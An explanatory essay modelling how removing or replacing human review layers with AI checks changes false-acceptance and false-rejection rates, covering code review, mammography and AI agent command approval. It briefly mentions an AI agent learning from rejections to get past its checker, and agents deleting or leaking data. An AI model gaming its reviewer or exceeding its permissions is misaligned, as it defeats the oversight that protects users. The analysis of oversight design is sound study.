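# Does removing human review layers raise or lower organizational error rates when AI is used?

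## What is a review layer, and what counts as an error?

A review layer is a step in an organization's procedure at which a person or a program must approve something before it goes ahead. Examples include a colleague reading a programmer's code before it ships, a second radiologist looking at a scan, and an official signing off a payment. Organizations add these layers because people make mistakes, but each layer takes time and adds salary costs. AI systems can now do part of the checking, so an organization can keep its reviewers, give them an AI adviser, or automate the approval. Whether having fewer human checks raises or lowers the error rate depends partly on what counts as an error.

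For example, a programmer on GitHub, a site where software teams keep their code, submits a change as a "pull request", and the team can require a set number of approvals before anyone merges it into the product. Under GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, a reviewer can comment, approve or request changes, and programmers cannot approve their own pull requests. *GOVERNANCE.md* for Node.js, an open-source project, requires two approvals, with an exception under which one is enough.

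The pull request is a proposal, meaning anything that someone submits for a yes or no. It is either good or bad, though nobody knows for certain which at the time, so reviewers can go wrong in two ways. They can let a bad proposal through, which is a false acceptance, or stop a good one, which is a false rejection. (In code review a no is rarely final. The author revises and tries again, so a false rejection often costs a few days rather than the whole change.)

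### Rules for combining approvals

*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) is the source of the standard way of thinking about review layers. It describes an organization by how it combines the judgments of fallible people. Each reviewer approves a good proposal with probability p_G and a bad one with probability p_B, and a useful reviewer has p_G above p_B. As a simplification, reviewers tell each other only yes or no, though real reviewers also leave comments.

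In series approval, which Sah and Stiglitz call a hierarchy, every reviewer must approve a proposal. In parallel approval, which they call a polyarchy, one approval is enough. Both are extreme cases of the k-of-n rule, under which a proposal passes if at least k of n reviewers approve it. Series approval accepts fewer bad proposals than parallel approval but rejects more good ones.

The effect of requiring two approvals (k = 2) depends on how many people review the change (n). Suppose, with invented numbers, that each reviewer approves 90% of good changes and 20% of bad ones, and that reviewers err independently. If there are two reviewers and both must approve, 4% of bad changes get through. If there are five reviewers and any two approvals are enough, 26% get through, more than the 20% a single reviewer would pass. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, prove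 the general result that, with the required number of approvals held fixed, a larger panel accepts more of everything, good and bad. A team can bring such a rule closer to series approval by configuring its GitHub repository so that an authorized reviewer's request for changes blocks the merge until that reviewer approves.

The order of review also affects how much time reviewers spend, but not how many errors they make. In a hierarchy, the upper level sees only the proposals that the lower level passed, while in a committee that requires unanimity, everyone reads every proposal. If reviewers judge the same way in both, the two accept exactly the same proposals, but the hierarchy spends less time on review.

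### Four meanings of "the error rate"

Two hypothetical teams each receive the same 1,000 changes, 900 good and 100 bad. One team requires one approval, and the other requires two in series. Both have the reviewers from the example above.

| Measure | One approval | Two approvals in series |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions per 100 proposals | 11.0 | 17.5 |
| Share of merged changes that are bad | 2.4% | 0.5% |
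| Number of bad changes merged | 20 | 4 |
| Total cost, if a false acceptance costs 10 and a false rejection 1 | 290 | 211 |
| Total cost, if a false acceptance costs 3 and a false rejection 1 | 150 | 183 |

Each row is a reasonable definition of the error rate, but which team does better depends on the row. The team with a single approval makes fewer errors per proposal, because the second reviewer stops 81 good changes to catch 16 bad ones. The team with two approvals does better when judged only by what was merged. Sah and Stiglitz make the same observation about hierarchies, which improve the ratio of good to bad projects among those accepted but reject many good ones in the process.

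When volume changes, the number of bad proposals accepted can also move in the opposite direction from any rate. If AI tools triple the number of changes and halve the number of bad merges per thousand submitted, the single-approval team goes from 20 bad merges to 30. Naito (2026) argues in *Flow-by-Flow* that in fields such as patent examination and litigation, tolerance depends on the absolute number of serious failures, so a falling rate is not enough if volume grows faster than the rate falls.

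Naito also separates the errors that review catches from those it misses, a distinction that matters when reading an organization's own statistics. Institutions respond to the errors they observe. If reviewers start skimming, they catch fewer errors, so the organization logs fewer even as its product gets worse.

In the model of Sah and Stiglitz, enough reviewers in the right arrangement could drive both errors to zero, however fallible each one is, provided they do better than chance. What prevents this is the cost of so much reviewing. With a fixed number of reviewers, a team that demands more approvals accepts fewer bad proposals only by rejecting more good ones. MacIver (2020) puts the trade-off in terms of car inspection: an inspector who is determined never to pass an unsafe car ends up rejecting every safe one as well. One way out, which MacIver suggests, is to put a cost on each kind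 of error and minimize the total. That is the measure in the last two rows of the table, and a single number, the cost ratio κ, is enough to describe how the costs fall:

κ = (share of bad proposals × cost of a false acceptance) / (share of good proposals × cost of a false rejection)

In symbols, κ = (π_B × c_FA) / (π_G × c_FR), where π_B and π_G are the shares of bad and good proposals, and c_FA and c_FR are the costs of a false acceptance and a false rejection. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, write the loss from any approval rule as the fraction of good proposals it rejects plus κ times the fraction of bad proposals it accepts. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) call the same quantity β. When κ equals 1, an organization with no reviewers would do equally well by accepting everything or by rejecting everything. When κ is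 below 1, accepting everything is the better of the two.

In the example, bad changes are a ninth as common as good ones, so κ is only about 1.1 if a false acceptance does ten times as much harm as a false rejection. If it does three times as much harm, κ is about 0.33 and the single approval is better. Even if the harm from each kind of error stays the same, κ falls by roughly half if programmers begin to use an AI tool that cuts the share of bad changes from 10% to 5%. A tool that produces more faulty code raises κ.

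To estimate κ, Li and Hai take the odds of a bad proposal from past cases that someone has since judged properly, and express both costs in one unit. They use a range where either is uncertain. The costs are usually harder to estimate, and I would guess they are hardest when the people who run the check don't bear the errors.

### The same two errors in four settings

| Setting | Proposal | False acceptance | False rejection |
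|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | Pass a scan as clear | A woman with cancer gets the all-clear | A healthy woman has to come back for more tests |
| Software | Merge a code change | A faulty change reaches the product | A sound change waits or dies |
| Command approval | Let an AI agent run a command | The agent deletes or leaks something | The agent stalls on a harmless step |
| Benefit administration | Send a debt notice | Someone who owes nothing gets a bill | A real overpayment goes uncollected |

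In benefit administration, a wrong debt notice hurts the recipient, while an uncollected overpayment hurts the agency's budget, so an agency that counts only its own losses will underestimate κ. The error labels depend on what is treated as the proposal. If the table had used a claim for payment instead of a debt notice, a false acceptance would mean paying someone who was not entitled to the money.

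In mammography, the proposal is to pass the scan. Where either of two readers can call a woman back, both must agree to clear her, so the programme uses series approval. Radiologists call a scan "positive" when it looks like cancer, so their false positive is a false rejection here. In *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), which restates Sah and Stiglitz for teams of people and machines, a false positive is the acceptance of a bad proposal. Statisticians' terms are also ambiguous, since Sah and Stiglitz call that error Type II and Li and Hai, working with the same model, call it type I. Writers on innovation funding sometimes prefer errors of commission and errors of omission, the terms in *Selection Regimes and Selection Errors*.

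### Four changes that people call removing a layer

An organization can remove a check without replacing it, as when a team lowers its required approvals from two to one. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user's permission before it runs a command, but its bypass mode turns those requests off. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode.

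Replacing a person with an automated check, meaning software that approves or blocks without a person deciding, keeps the layer but gives it the software's p_G and p_B, which may be better or worse than the person's. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) introduced this option for code in September. An administrator can let Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, give an approval that counts toward the required number, so two required approvals may come from one person and one program. The setting is off by default, administrators can limit it to certain files, and a new edit to the change cancels Copilot's approval just as it would a person's.

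An organization can also replace several reviewers with one AI-assisted reviewer, a person who sees an AI's advice while deciding. For example, every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve, though that assessment alone does not count as an approval. A team that goes from two human approvals to one because the remaining reviewer can read the assessment has made this kind of cut. It has also given up blind review, in which reviewers judge before they see what a colleague or the AI concluded. The relevant p_G and p_B are then those of the person and the AI together, and nobody can calculate them from how well each does alone.

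An organization can also send people only the doubtful cases. A model scores each proposal, and the organization sets thresholds for how strong the evidence must be. The software approves proposals that score well, blocks those that score badly, and passes the rest to a person. Most proposals never reach human review, and no one reviews a bad proposal that the model confidently scores as good. Claude Code's auto mode works roughly this way. An automated check approves or blocks the agent's actions, and after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

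Cutting management layers can also remove review layers, but the two are not the same. *AI Organizations Without Managers* (Lin, 2026) describes a payments company that reduced its management to two or three layers and gave an AI system the managers' work of gathering and passing on information. A manager who only relays reports is not a review layer as the term is used here, but a manager who must sign off on purchases is. If a company eliminates that manager's position, it also removes the sign-off.

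### Why organizations disagree about human checks

In *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks*, Paul Cheek (2026), who teaches entrepreneurship at MIT, argues that the firms most likely to fall behind are those that keep a person in the loop for decisions a machine could already have made. Cheek's examples are pricing adjustments, supply-chain routing and customer-support queries. In these cases, Cheek writes, human hesitation "is not a safety feature; it is a bottleneck". Cheek does not extend this claim to all decisions. Cheek also concedes that firms face a "reliability tax" when they first deploy an AI agent, because people may spend longer auditing its output than they would have spent doing the work.

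This is mainly an argument about speed, which the table of error rates above does not include. Speed can be counted as part of the harm from false rejections, since an approval that comes too late may be worth no more than a rejection. That is true in Cheek's example of automatic emergency braking, but usually not for a pricing change that waits until Thursday.

Amazon, by contrast, added human review in March 2026. After outages that cost it millions of orders, it began a 90-day "code safety reset" requiring two people to review each change to about 335 critical retail systems, NDTV reported, citing Business Insider. Some coverage blamed AI coding tools. Amazon rejected that, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. The episode is therefore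 weak evidence about AI, but it shows a large firm using human review to try to reduce bad changes.

Adding a reviewer helps only if that person judges the AI's output independently. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the technology executive Tony Bader warns that by the time a manager clicks "approve", an AI system may already have ranked the options, summarized the evidence and set the default. He says oversight becomes "ceremonial" if managers must then justify every departure from the system's recommendation. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls the result "fictional human oversight" and proposes testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence and authority to judge independently.

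Bader offers this as a warning rather than a measurement, but it can be expressed in the terms above. A reviewer who approves everything has a p_G and a p_B of 1. Although removing this layer would leave one fewer safeguard on the organization chart, it would not change any row of the error table, because the layer stops neither bad proposals nor good ones.

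## What does removing a layer do when reviewers err independently?

Two reviewers err independently if, among good proposals and among bad ones separately, a mistake by one doesn't change the probability of a mistake by the other. Under that assumption, p_G, p_B and the approval rule determine both of an organization's error rates, so we can calculate when removing a reviewer helps. Real reviewers often share blind spots, so the results are a baseline for comparison and don't forecast actual error rates.

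### Removing a reviewer from series approval

If each reviewer approves a proposal with probability p, then n independent reviewers in series all approve it with probability pⁿ. Bad proposals therefore get through at the rate p_Bⁿ, and good ones fail at the rate 1 − p_Gⁿ. With one reviewer fewer, the exponent drops to n − 1. Both kinds of proposal then pass more often, so false acceptances rise and false rejections fall. The rise in false acceptances is

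p_B^(n−1) − p_Bⁿ = p_B^(n−1) × (1 − p_B).

This is the chance that everyone who stays approves a bad proposal that the departing reviewer would have stopped. By the same reasoning, false rejections fall by p_G^(n−1) × (1 − p_G). The cost ratio κ puts the two changes on one scale, so removal helps if

κ × p_B^(n−1) × (1 − p_B) < p_G^(n−1) × (1 − p_G).

Solving for κ gives a break-even value of (p_G / p_B)^(n−1) × (1 − p_G) / (1 − p_B). Removing a layer helps when κ is below this value and hurts when κ is above it.

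Take reviewers who each approve 80% of good proposals and 25% of bad ones.

| Reviewers in series | Bad proposals accepted | Good proposals rejected | Break-even κ for dropping one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 20% | 0.27 |
| 2 | 6.25% | 36% | 0.85 |
| 3 | 1.6% | 48.8% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 59.0% | 8.7 |

Going from two reviewers to one quadruples false acceptances, from 6.25% to 25%, and cuts false rejections from 36% to 20%. If the two errors are equally harmful and half the proposals are bad, κ is 1, above the break-even value of 0.85, and the total error rate rises from 21.1% to 22.5%. If 30% are bad, κ is about 0.43 and the total falls from 27.1% to 21.5%. With these reviewers, removing the layer raises the total error rate only when more than about 46% of proposals are bad.

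Each extra layer multiplies the break-even κ by p_G / p_B, which is 3.2 here. Fewer bad proposals remain after each approval, so the next reviewer mostly stops good ones. If 1% of proposals are bad, a fourth reviewer is worth having only if a false acceptance does more than about 865 times as much harm as a false rejection. Long chains can reject many good proposals even when each reviewer rejects very few. *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) cites an account of Procter & Gamble in which new product proposals often went through more than 40 reviews before they reached the chief executive. If each of 40 independent reviews stopped just 1% of good proposals, together they would stop about a third of them.

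Removing a reviewer has the opposite effect in parallel approval, where a proposal fails only if all n reviewers reject it. The proposal passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and dropping one reviewer lowers that by p × (1 − p)^(n−1), so there are fewer false acceptances and more false rejections. With the reviewers above, going from two in parallel to one reduces false acceptances from 43.75% to 25% and raises false rejections from 4% to 20%. The break-even κ is again 0.85, but here removing the reviewer helps when κ is above that value.

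### Another use for the second reviewer

Sah and Stiglitz explain the two-reviewer case by imagining that both people judge every proposal. The approval rule matters only when the two disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p), or for 32% of good proposals and 37.5% of bad ones in the example. Series approval rejects all of these split cases, and parallel approval accepts them all. If the split cases are worth accepting on average, which is the removal condition for n = 2, there is no point in requiring a second approval.

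When two reviewers disagree, each is equally likely to be the one who approved, so a single reviewer accepts half of those proposals. A single reviewer's error rates are therefore exactly midway between the rates when both must approve and the rates when either can. One reviewer accepts 25% of bad proposals, compared with 6.25% when both must approve and 43.75% when either can, and rejects 20% of good ones, compared with 36% and 4%. On accuracy alone, one reviewer never beats both ways of using two. Where removing the second approval reduces errors, having the second reviewer recheck the first reviewer's rejections instead reduces them by twice as much. If 30% of proposals are bad and both kinds of error count equally, the total error rate is 27.1% when both must approve, 21.5% with one reviewer and 15.9% when the second reviewer hears appeals. Appeals also take less time than second approvals,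 because the second reviewer sees 37% of proposals instead of 64%.

The case for keeping only one reviewer then depends on the cost of reviewing, which Sah and Stiglitz's 1988 paper treats as a fixed amount per evaluation. In the example where half the proposals are bad, removing the second approval adds about 1.4 errors per 100 proposals. It saves 52.5 reviews, because the second reviewer reads only what the first one passed. The cut is therefore worthwhile if an error costs less than about 38 reviews. That seems likely for a typo on a website, but not for a bad change to a payment system.

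Review structure also affects delay. Sah and Stiglitz expect the longest delay per accepted project when reviewers work one after another, and the shortest when all members of a committee read at once, though the committee does more reviewing.

### Removing someone from a committee

Most teams that count approvals use a k-of-n rule, under which a proposal passes with probability

Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n−j),

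where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j reviewers out of n. The next table applies several rules to the same reviewers, and its last two columns assume equal costs.

| Rule | Bad accepted | Good rejected | Total error, 50% bad | Total error, 30% bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 25.0% | 20.0% | 22.5% | 21.5% |
| Two, both must approve | 6.3% | 36.0% | 21.1% | 27.1% |
| Two, either can approve | 43.8% | 4.0% | 23.9% | 15.9% |
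| Three, two must approve | 15.6% | 10.4% | 13.0% | 12.0% |
| Two pairs, one pair must agree to approve | 12.1% | 13.0% | 12.5% | 12.7% |

Cutting a panel of three that decides by majority to a single reviewer raises both kinds of error, so the cut doesn't improve accuracy at any value of κ. The trade-off between the two errors occurs in pure series approval, where a cut always makes the organization more lenient, and in pure parallel approval, where a cut always makes it stricter.

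An organization that cuts the panel from three reviewers to two must choose how many approvals to require. If it still requires two, both reviewers must approve (series approval), and it will reject far more good proposals. If it requires only one, it will accept far more bad ones. Teams can move to series approval without noticing, for instance when a reviewer leaves and nobody edits the settings.

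Sah and Stiglitz work out how many approvals to require. Exactly k approvals out of n are good enough if

(p_G / p_B)^k × ((1 − p_G) / (1 − p_B))^(n−k) ≥ κ.

The left side measures how much likelier that vote is for a good proposal than for a bad one. With three of the example's reviewers it is 2.7 for two approvals and 0.23 for one, so majority rule is best for any κ between those values. When proposals get worse or false acceptances get costlier, the required number goes up. When the committee shrinks, the best number of approvals goes down, but by less than the number of people who left. If reviewers wrongly reject good proposals as often as they wrongly approve bad ones, it falls by about one for every two departures. (Sah and Stiglitz derive this with a smooth approximation, so it is a rough guide for a panel of three or four.)

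They also let the organization choose its size. When reviewing costs more, it chooses a smaller committee and requires fewer approvals. When the mix of proposals is better, a hierarchy chooses fewer levels, while a polyarchy chooses more units because another chance to approve a proposal is worth more when most proposals are good.

The last row of the table shows an arrangement that the 1985 paper loosely compares to a market economy. Each firm is a two-person hierarchy, and an idea that one firm rejects can go to another. Two such firms make fewer errors of both kinds than a single reviewer, though they may need up to four people. Removing one firm leaves strict series approval, while removing one person from each firm leaves lenient parallel approval, so two cuts of the same size have opposite effects. *Design of Decision-Making Organizations* (Christensen and Knudsen, 2010) extends the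 analysis to the full range of structures between pure hierarchy and pure polyarchy.

### What happens when the remaining reviewers adjust

All these figures hold p_G and p_B fixed as the organization changes. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) defend this with a model in which each reviewer sees a single hint that a project is good or bad. If the hint is right more often than wrong for both kinds of project, no reviewer gains by voting against it, whatever the approval rule. But they leave out reviewers who approve everything, and real reviewers can also decide how strong the evidence must be for approval.

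An earlier working paper by Sah and Stiglitz, *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984, published in 1986), models reviewers who see a noisy estimate of a project's value and choose a cut-off for approving it. Reviewers in parallel set stricter cut-offs than reviewers in series, who can be more lenient because someone else must also approve. This can reverse which structure is better. With fixed approval rates, a worse mix of projects favours series approval. But in the paper's worked example, where reviewers choose their own cut-offs and the stakes are symmetric, parallel approval earns more whenever fewer than half the projects are good. The parallel reviewers become so strict that they approve no bad projects, and the second reviewer approves some good projects that the first rejected.

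Whether removing a reviewer reduces errors also depends on how much the reviewers adjust their thresholds. Suppose the example's reviewers judge quality with normally distributed noise, so that a stricter threshold lowers both p_G and p_B. With 30% bad proposals and equal costs, removing one of two reviewers in series cuts the total error rate from 27.1% to 21.5%. If the remaining reviewer adjusts the threshold to suit deciding alone, the rate falls to 19.2%. But if both reviewers stay and relax their thresholds until each approves about 95% of good proposals and 56% of bad ones, the rate is 15.9%. Removing a reviewer helped only because both had been as strict as if each were deciding alone.

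More generally, an organization that can set its reviewers' thresholds never loses accuracy by adding an independent reviewer, since it can tell that person to approve everything. If a team finds that dropping an approval reduces its errors, it should check whether more lenient reviewers would have reduced them further. This only works if the reviewers actually become more lenient, and it may be hard to get a compliance officer to approve half of the bad proposals.

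A reviewer left alone can also become stricter to limit false acceptances, but will then reject more good proposals. Under the same assumption about noise, a single reviewer who kept false acceptances at the pair's 6.25% would approve only 49% of good proposals, compared with 64% for the pair.

There is some evidence that people adjust how they vote when the approval rule changes. The venture capital firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson found that promising startups were not getting enough votes from its investment committee, so it changed the rule to require only one yes. Committee members then became much less inclined to vote yes, and the change did not have the effect the firm wanted. Piezunka and Schilke (2023) describe this case in *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure* and test the mechanism in an experiment. Participants played partners in a venture capital firm and voted on startups,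 with different numbers of yes votes required to invest. When fewer were required, participants were less willing to vote yes, which partly offset the looser rule.

Piezunka and Schilke varied the number of votes required rather than removing a person, and their theory assumes that everyone knows the voting rule, votes in secret and wants the same outcome. Still, their result suggests that the fixed-rate formulas overstate how much both error rates change when an organization lowers its approval requirement. I expect reviewers to adjust less when they don't know how many others will review the same work or when they follow a checklist.

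### When the number of approvals is fixed

In the cases so far, a stricter procedure accepted fewer proposals, but a grant agency with money for 50 projects will fund 50 however many rounds of review it holds. If it adds a round, it must let more applicants through the earlier one. Lagziel and Lehrer (2022) prove in *Dynamic screening* that the extra round can then make the final selection worse, even if the new round is more accurate than the first.

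In their example, a preventive treatment is available for 5% of a population. Each person's true risk is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and a test measures it with an error of up to 0.25 in either direction. Under the old policy, the 5% with the highest scores get treatment. Under the new one, the top 10% take a second test with an error of at most 0.2, and the half who score higher on it get treatment. The people treated under the new policy have a lower average risk than those treated under the old one.

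The loss comes from the looser first cut. The top 10% includes people whose true risk is too low for them to have reached the top 5%, and the second test can't reliably tell them apart from the rest because the remaining people are so similar. The effect is small in this example, with an average risk of about 0.925 for the one-test policy and 0.922 for the two-test policy, compared with 0.975 for a perfect test.

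The result also depends on the second stage ignoring the first score, so that someone who barely made the top 10% competes on equal terms with someone who came first. An agency that ranked people on both scores together could not do worse than with the first score alone. The theorems also exclude policies under which one stage does almost none of the screening and, when the second test is more accurate, policies under which that test does almost all of it. Lagziel and Lehrer justify this on the grounds that the final interview is expensive, so organizations rarely let every applicant reach it.

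The effect also depends on selectivity. Two stages beat one when the organization accepts a large enough share of candidates, which in the treatment example happens once supply covers more than about 70% of people. Many stages that each reject only a few candidates come close to perfect selection, even if every stage is equally noisy. So removing one round is most likely to improve selection where an organization picks a small share of candidates in two rounds and doesn't use the first round's evaluations in the second. Hiring and grant panels may work this way, but code review generally doesn't, because a team has no quota of changes to merge.

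### Evidence from mutual funds

To test these predictions, a researcher needs to know which proposals an organization rejected and how they would have turned out. Few organizations keep such records. Mutual funds are an exception, because American regulators make them disclose their holdings and market prices show how the stocks they didn't buy performed.

In what the paper describes as the first large-sample test of the model, Csaszar studied 153,457 decisions to buy by 609 American stock funds from late 2004 to early 2007. Csaszar classified the funds using the research firm Morningstar's descriptions of how each one made decisions. One person ran 324 of the funds. In 233, several managers decided together, which Csaszar treated as series approval. In the other 52, several managers each bought on their own authority, which Csaszar treated as parallel approval.

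A purchase was a false acceptance if the stock did worse over the next quarter than the average stock in the fund's usual range. Passing up a stock that did at least as well as that average was a false rejection. To make funds comparable, Csaszar scored each one against 100,000 random portfolios of the same size, drawn from the stocks the fund might have bought.

Parallel and series funds differed as Sah and Stiglitz predict. Parallel funds bought an average of 26 stocks a quarter, while series funds bought 16. Parallel funds also made fewer false rejections and more false acceptances, with each difference roughly 0.15 to 0.18 points on the standardized scale. Csaszar estimates that reducing one type of error by 0.15 points would raise a fund's annual return by about 13%, for example from 10% to 11.3%. Funds with a single manager fell in between, as the theory predicts, but their difference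 from the series funds was not statistically significant.

The two differences cancelled out, so structure changed the kind of mistake that funds made but not the total. The two error scores summed to about zero for every structure, as they would if funds picked stocks at random. Structure also explained less than 1% of the variation in either error. Csaszar regards stock-picking as an unusually hard test because returns are so close to random, and he expects larger effects elsewhere. That is plausible, but the fund data can't confirm it.

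The study also doesn't show what happens to a fund that drops a manager, because it compares funds with different structures, and almost none of them changed structure during the period. Csaszar argues that hidden differences between funds are an unlikely explanation for the results, partly because structure had no detectable effect on sales, which managers described as semi-automatic. But a difference in managers' taste for volatile stocks seems hard to exclude. A fund whose managers prefer such stocks will own more big winners and more big losers than a random portfolio of the same size, so it will score low on false rejections and high on false acceptances. If managers who decide independently are more drawn to volatile stocks, the data would look much the same. The study supports the predicted direction of the two errors, but it is weaker evidence that the voting rule alone causes the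 difference.

### Which assumptions fail in practice

The formulas treat reviewers as interchangeable. If reviewers differ, the removal condition uses the combined approval rates of those who stay and the rejection rates of the one who leaves. An organization may therefore be able to safely remove a lenient reviewer who catches little, but not a more accurate colleague in the same chain.

Reviewers may also want different things. A security engineer and a product manager can read the same change correctly and still disagree about whether to ship it. Csaszar and Eklund (2026), in *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, show that an organization that requires unanimity behaves roughly as if it valued each option as its least enthusiastic member does. This makes it more risk-averse than its members are on average, while letting any one member approve pushes it towards taking risks. When a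 company removes the security engineer's sign-off, it loses a check on errors and changes which proposals it counts as good.

Removing a reviewer can also change the mix of proposals people submit. In the example, a good proposal is about ten times as likely as a bad one to pass two reviewers in series, but only 3.2 times as likely to pass one. With one reviewer, people who want their proposals accepted therefore have less reason to make them good. Sah and Stiglitz model this in the 1984 paper, with inventors who choose what to submit. Which structure attracts the better mix depends on how strict the reviewers are and how much inventors gain just from submitting. With the approval rates used here, series approval attracts the better mix, so a cut that looks harmless at today's share of bad proposals could raise that share.

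Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, and the one that affects the numbers most. Two reviewers with the same training, checklist or AI summary will tend to miss the same things. If they always agree, the second stops nothing that the first passes, so removing either one changes neither error rate. If their errors are partly correlated, removing one lets through fewer extra bad proposals than the formulas predict, but also rescues fewer good ones. The break-even κ can move in either direction, depending on whether reviewers agree more about the good proposals or the bad ones.

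## How accurate must AI-assisted review be to replace a human layer?

The calculations so far assume that one reviewer is removed and the others work as before. If the remaining reviewer also gets an AI adviser, the right comparison is between that assisted reviewer and the original pair. An assisted reviewer can be much more accurate than one unaided reviewer but still less accurate than two.

### Two people in series or one with an AI

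The two reviewers from the earlier example, who each approve 80% of good proposals and 25% of bad ones, pass 64% and 6.25% when they work in series. Suppose that one AI-assisted reviewer would pass 90% of good proposals and 15% of bad ones. (These rates are invented, and an organization would have to measure how much its own people catch when they work with an AI.) The replacement cuts false rejections from 36% to 10% and raises false acceptances from 6.25% to 15%. The break-even κ is the ratio of the two changes:

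(0.36 − 0.10) / (0.15 − 0.0625) ≈ 3.0.

The replacement is better than the pair if κ is below about 3. If 30% of proposals are bad and false acceptances and false rejections cost the same, κ is 0.43 and the replacement lowers the total error rate from 27.1% to 11.5%, slightly below the 12.0% for three unaided people deciding by majority. If 10% of proposals are bad, the pair is better only when a false acceptance costs more than about 27 times as much as a false rejection.

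However, a larger share of the proposals that the assisted reviewer accepts is bad. *Odds Law* (2026), a mathematical paper on combining unreliable steps, proves that a check multiplies the odds that accepted work is good by p_G / p_B, the rate at which it accepts good work divided by the rate at which it accepts bad work, provided the checker's errors are independent of the author's. The pair multiplies the odds by 10.2 and the assisted reviewer by 6. If 30% of proposals are bad, 4.0% of what the pair accepts is bad, against 6.7% for the assisted reviewer. Replacing the pair therefore looks like a failure to anyone who judges it only by released work.

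### Adjusting the threshold

The assisted reviewer in this example is better than an unaided person at telling good proposals from bad ones, but more lenient than the pair. An organization can change the reviewer's leniency without changing its accuracy.

The equal-variance normal model, which also lies behind the earlier figures for reviewers who adjust their thresholds, separates the two. A reviewer's scores for good and bad proposals follow two normal curves of the same width, and the good ones average d standard deviations higher. Moving the threshold leaves d, the measure of accuracy, unchanged:

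d = Φ⁻¹(p_G) − Φ⁻¹(p_B),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For the unaided reviewer d is 0.842 + 0.674 = 1.516, and for the assisted one it is 1.282 + 1.036 = 2.318.

A stricter assisted reviewer can match the pair's rate of false acceptances, letting through only 6.25% of bad proposals. Since Φ⁻¹(0.0625) is −1.534, Φ⁻¹(p_G) must then be 2.318 − 1.534 = 0.784, so the assisted reviewer passes about 78% of good proposals (p_G), compared with the pair's 64%. With a slightly higher threshold, the assisted reviewer makes fewer errors of both kinds than the pair.

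At a κ of 3, the lenient assisted reviewer and the pair each have a loss of roughly 0.55 on Li and Hai's measure. If the assisted reviewer is stricter, passing 75% of good proposals and 5% of bad ones, the loss falls to 0.25 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.40. The pair can't match this by adjusting their own thresholds, which are already close to their best at that κ. A company that tried the AI only at the lenient setting would find no benefit and might stop using a tool that could have cut its losses by more than a quarter.

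AI checkers have thresholds too. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) studies models that look for the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. It calls a model's overall tendency to accept or reject steps its "strictness" and treats it as something engineers can control. Following earlier work, it scores a model by the harmonic mean of its success rates on correct and incorrect cases. That score does not depend on κ. The lenient reviewer would score above 0.87 and the strict one 0.84, although the strict one is much better at a κ of 3. An organization choosing an AI checker therefore needs both rates, preferably at several thresholds.

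A strict threshold makes most sense where a rejection only triggers another attempt, as when an AI agent rewrites code that failed a check. *Odds Law* also analyzes this case, assuming that each attempt is independent and has the same chance of being bad. The expected number of attempts is then one divided by the chance that the check accepts. If 30% of attempts are bad, the agent needs about 1.5 attempts per acceptance with the lenient reviewer and about 1.9 with the strict one, while the share of accepted proposals that are bad falls from 6.7% to 2.8%. The calculation fails if the agent learns from each rejection how to get past the reviewer.

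### Better on both errors, worse on both, or a trade

Replacing the pair with a single reviewer reduces both kinds of error if that reviewer passes more than 64% of good proposals and less than 6.25% of bad ones. If the reviewer passes fewer good proposals and more bad ones than that, both kinds of error increase. Otherwise, one falls and the other rises, and whether the change is an improvement overall depends on κ.

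| Single reviewer | Good approved | Bad approved | Compared with the pair | Replace the pair if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted, lenient | 90% | 15% | Trade: more lenient | κ is below about 3.0 |
| Assisted, strict | 75% | 5% | Better on both | Always |
| Assisted, very strict | 50% | 1% | Trade: stricter | κ is above about 2.7 |
| Unaided, fairly strict | 59% | 10% | Worse on both | Never |

The first three rows describe the same person using the same AI. This reviewer makes fewer errors of both kinds than the pair at any threshold that lets through between 2.5% and 6.25% of bad proposals.

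Under the normal model, a reviewer has some threshold that beats the pair on both errors if and only if the reviewer's d is above 1.89. When the threshold is set so that a reviewer is right equally often about good and bad proposals, the unaided reviewer is right 78% of the time, and a replacement for the pair must be right 83% of the time. The assisted reviewer in the example is right 88% of the time.

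The standard is higher if the two people would otherwise discuss each proposal. Two independent reviewers who combined their impressions perfectly would have a d of 1.516 × √2 = 2.14, so one person would have to be right 86% of the time to match them. Two reviewers working in series do worse because each passes on only a yes or no decision.

How accurate the AI must be depends on how the person uses its advice. If the person always follows the AI's recommendation, the AI must be right 83% of the time. If the person weighs the AI's score and their own impression ideally, and the errors of the two are independent, the squares of the two d values add up. In that best case, an AI that is right only 71% of the time would be enough, even though it is less accurate than the person it advises. A person who ignores the advice gains nothing from it, however accurate the AI is. The AI's judgment could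 also be kept as a separate vote, with a second person deciding only when the AI and the first person disagree.

All these thresholds rely on the normal curves, which assume that bad proposals become steadily rarer as scores rise. AI may break that assumption by making some bad work look excellent. Suppose 10% of bad proposals look exactly like good ones to the AI and to anyone who reads its advice. Take a reviewer with the same starting rates, passing 90% of good proposals and 15% of bad ones. Once made strict enough to pass only 6.25% of bad proposals, this reviewer would pass about 58% of good ones, compared with 64% for the pair. The rates at the lenient setting can't show whether such lookalikes exist, so an organization has to measure both rates at the threshold it intends to use.

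### When a layer can change the work

The discussion so far has covered reviewers who can only approve or reject work. Many layers also change the work, as when an editor rewrites a paragraph or a senior official overturns a junior's decision. *Optimal Integration* (Zhong, 2025) models decisions that pass through several such layers, human or machine, each of which can correct existing errors and introduce new ones.

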